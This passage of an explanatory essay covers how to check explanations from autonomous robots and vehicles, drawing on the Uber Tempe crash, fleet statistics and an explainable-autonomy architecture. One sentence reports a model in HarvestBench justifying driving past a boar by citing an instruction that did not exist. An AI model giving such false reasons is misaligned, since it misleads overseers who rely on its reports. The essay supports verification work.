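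Seventeen people also rated 48 of the explanations, and the highest ratings were the most common. The researchers report "strong agreement" based on a Cronbach's alpha of 0.979. This statistic shows that ratings were consistent across the five criteria, such as satisfaction and usefulness. It doesn't show that participants agreed with one another or that the explanations were true. Participants often disagreed about how good the wrong explanations were.

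The blockchain makes this problem harder to notice, because a reader may trust an answer more if it comes from a protected log. The digests protect some of the original messages, but not the filter's conclusions or the language model's wording. Each sentence in the answer should therefore link to the messages that support it.

### Testing a stated reason

Llama 2 did not steer the simulated robot, so its answers summarize the log rather than report its own reasoning. If a model both controls the robot and states its reasons, a reviewer has to ask whether those reasons influenced the action. In HarvestBench, for example, one model justified driving past a boar by citing a line that was not in its instructions.

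A reviewer can test a stated reason by changing the input it mentions. Suppose the weeding robot's record lists "person at 9 m" as the reason for stopping. The reviewer removes the person from the recorded data and replays the decision. If the robot still stops, something else was enough to stop it, and the stated reason was at best incomplete. If it drives on, the person did affect the decision. The result is reliable only if the reviewer replays both the original and the edited data several times, because replays can vary even with identical inputs.

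TRACE's counterfactuals would be easy to test this way. For the simulated warehouse robot, a reviewer could move the worker just beyond the recorded 2.0 m threshold and see whether the robot slows down instead of stopping. Temel doesn't report such a test, although it would be better evidence than checking whether the field contains text.

### The case for and against later review

A gate can check actions only against rules someone has written. In Tempe, the software's design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, so checking against that design more often would not have helped. The investigation identified the gap, and Uber changed the software so that it keeps an object's earlier positions when it reclassifies the object.

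Later review can also reveal that a safeguard is doing harm. Uber had introduced the one-second delay to avoid unnecessary braking, but in Tempe it suppressed braking for a person. Uber removed the delay after the crash and later told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased. By then it was testing at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h), so the result may not apply at higher speeds.

Some patterns are visible only across a fleet. Suppose 100 weeding robots detect a person late 60 times in a season, and 45 of those cases happen when the sun is low. If only 10% of the robots' driving near people happens under a low sun, we would expect about six low-sun cases by chance. A farm with one late detection could dismiss it as bad luck, but the manufacturer would have good reason to investigate the cameras.

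Incident counts alone can be hard to interpret. Uber's fleet had 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. This might mean the test cars braked in ways other drivers didn't expect. To find out, a reviewer would need the recordings and a comparison with ordinary cars on the same roads.

Companies can review their data before an accident happens. About 23 minutes before the Tempe crash, the operator had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds on the same road. Uber could check recordings of its operators but rarely did. If her earlier trips contained similar behaviour, a routine check could have revealed it before the crash. Winfield and colleagues note that airlines and hospitals investigate hundreds or thousands of minor incidents and near misses each year.

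Review after an incident can't help the person who has already been hurt, and its benefits for others may take a long time to prove. If the weeding robots had injured someone once every 10,000 working hours on average, they would need to work for about 30,000 hours without an injury before reviewers could be 95% confident that the rate had fallen. Twenty robots that each work 1,000 hours a year would need a year and a half to reach that total.

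Hindsight can also bias a reviewer. Someone who knows that the object in the road was a person can easily see signs of a person in every frame. A fair reviewer asks whether the software should have slowed down for an object it couldn't classify, given what it had detected by then. A record of the data available at each moment helps to answer this, but only if the reviewer ignores what happened next.

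### Designing explanations in from the start

In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) argue that developers should plan for explanations when they design a robot, as they do for safety. They propose sending all the robot's information through a "central executive" made up of an agent and an explainer. The agent makes the high-level decisions by reasoning with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. The explainer stores the information the agent had and the plan it chose. Neural networks perform only narrower tasks, such as recognising objects in images. To avoid bottlenecks, components may also communicate directly, as long as the central executive gets the same information.

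The design covers questions about the past. In one example, a rover inspecting a nuclear waste store is driving to waypoint B when it detects an obstacle and goes to waypoint C instead. If the operator asks why, the explainer can name the obstacle and the rule against collisions, and could show an image for the operator to check.

An inspector can also ask why the rover can't go to a certain place. The explainer then has the agent evaluate the instruction to go there without carrying it out, which Luckcuck and colleagues call a "dry run". If the place is too close to a waste drum, the answer names the rule that prevents the move. Before work begins, a farmer could ask the weeding robot why it can't enter the strip beside the footpath, and would find out if someone had forgotten to load that rule.

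A dry run of Uber's software with a person crossing away from a crosswalk might have exposed the gap before the Tempe crash. But someone would have had to think of testing that case, much as someone has to think of a rule. A dry run also starts from beliefs the agent already has or the inspector supplies, so it can show that the weeding robot would stop for a person 8 m away, but not that its detector would pick up a person behind tall plants.

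The explanations also have to suit the people who use them. Luckcuck and colleagues recommend finding out, before building the system, what operators, regulators and others need to know. They also recommend giving shorter explanations in an emergency. They mention two small studies, with 30 and 38 participants, in which people often preferred explanations that referred to the robot's goal. In the larger study, participants may have preferred these explanations because they were longer and more detailed.

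Luckcuck and colleagues had not yet built their system when they described it. Their design would make high-level decisions easier to inspect, because the agent's rules are explicit and software can check them before the robot runs. The neural network that supplies the agent's beliefs would be no easier to explain. If the network classified a person as a post, the explainer could correctly report that the robot had driven on because the agent believed there was a post beside the row.
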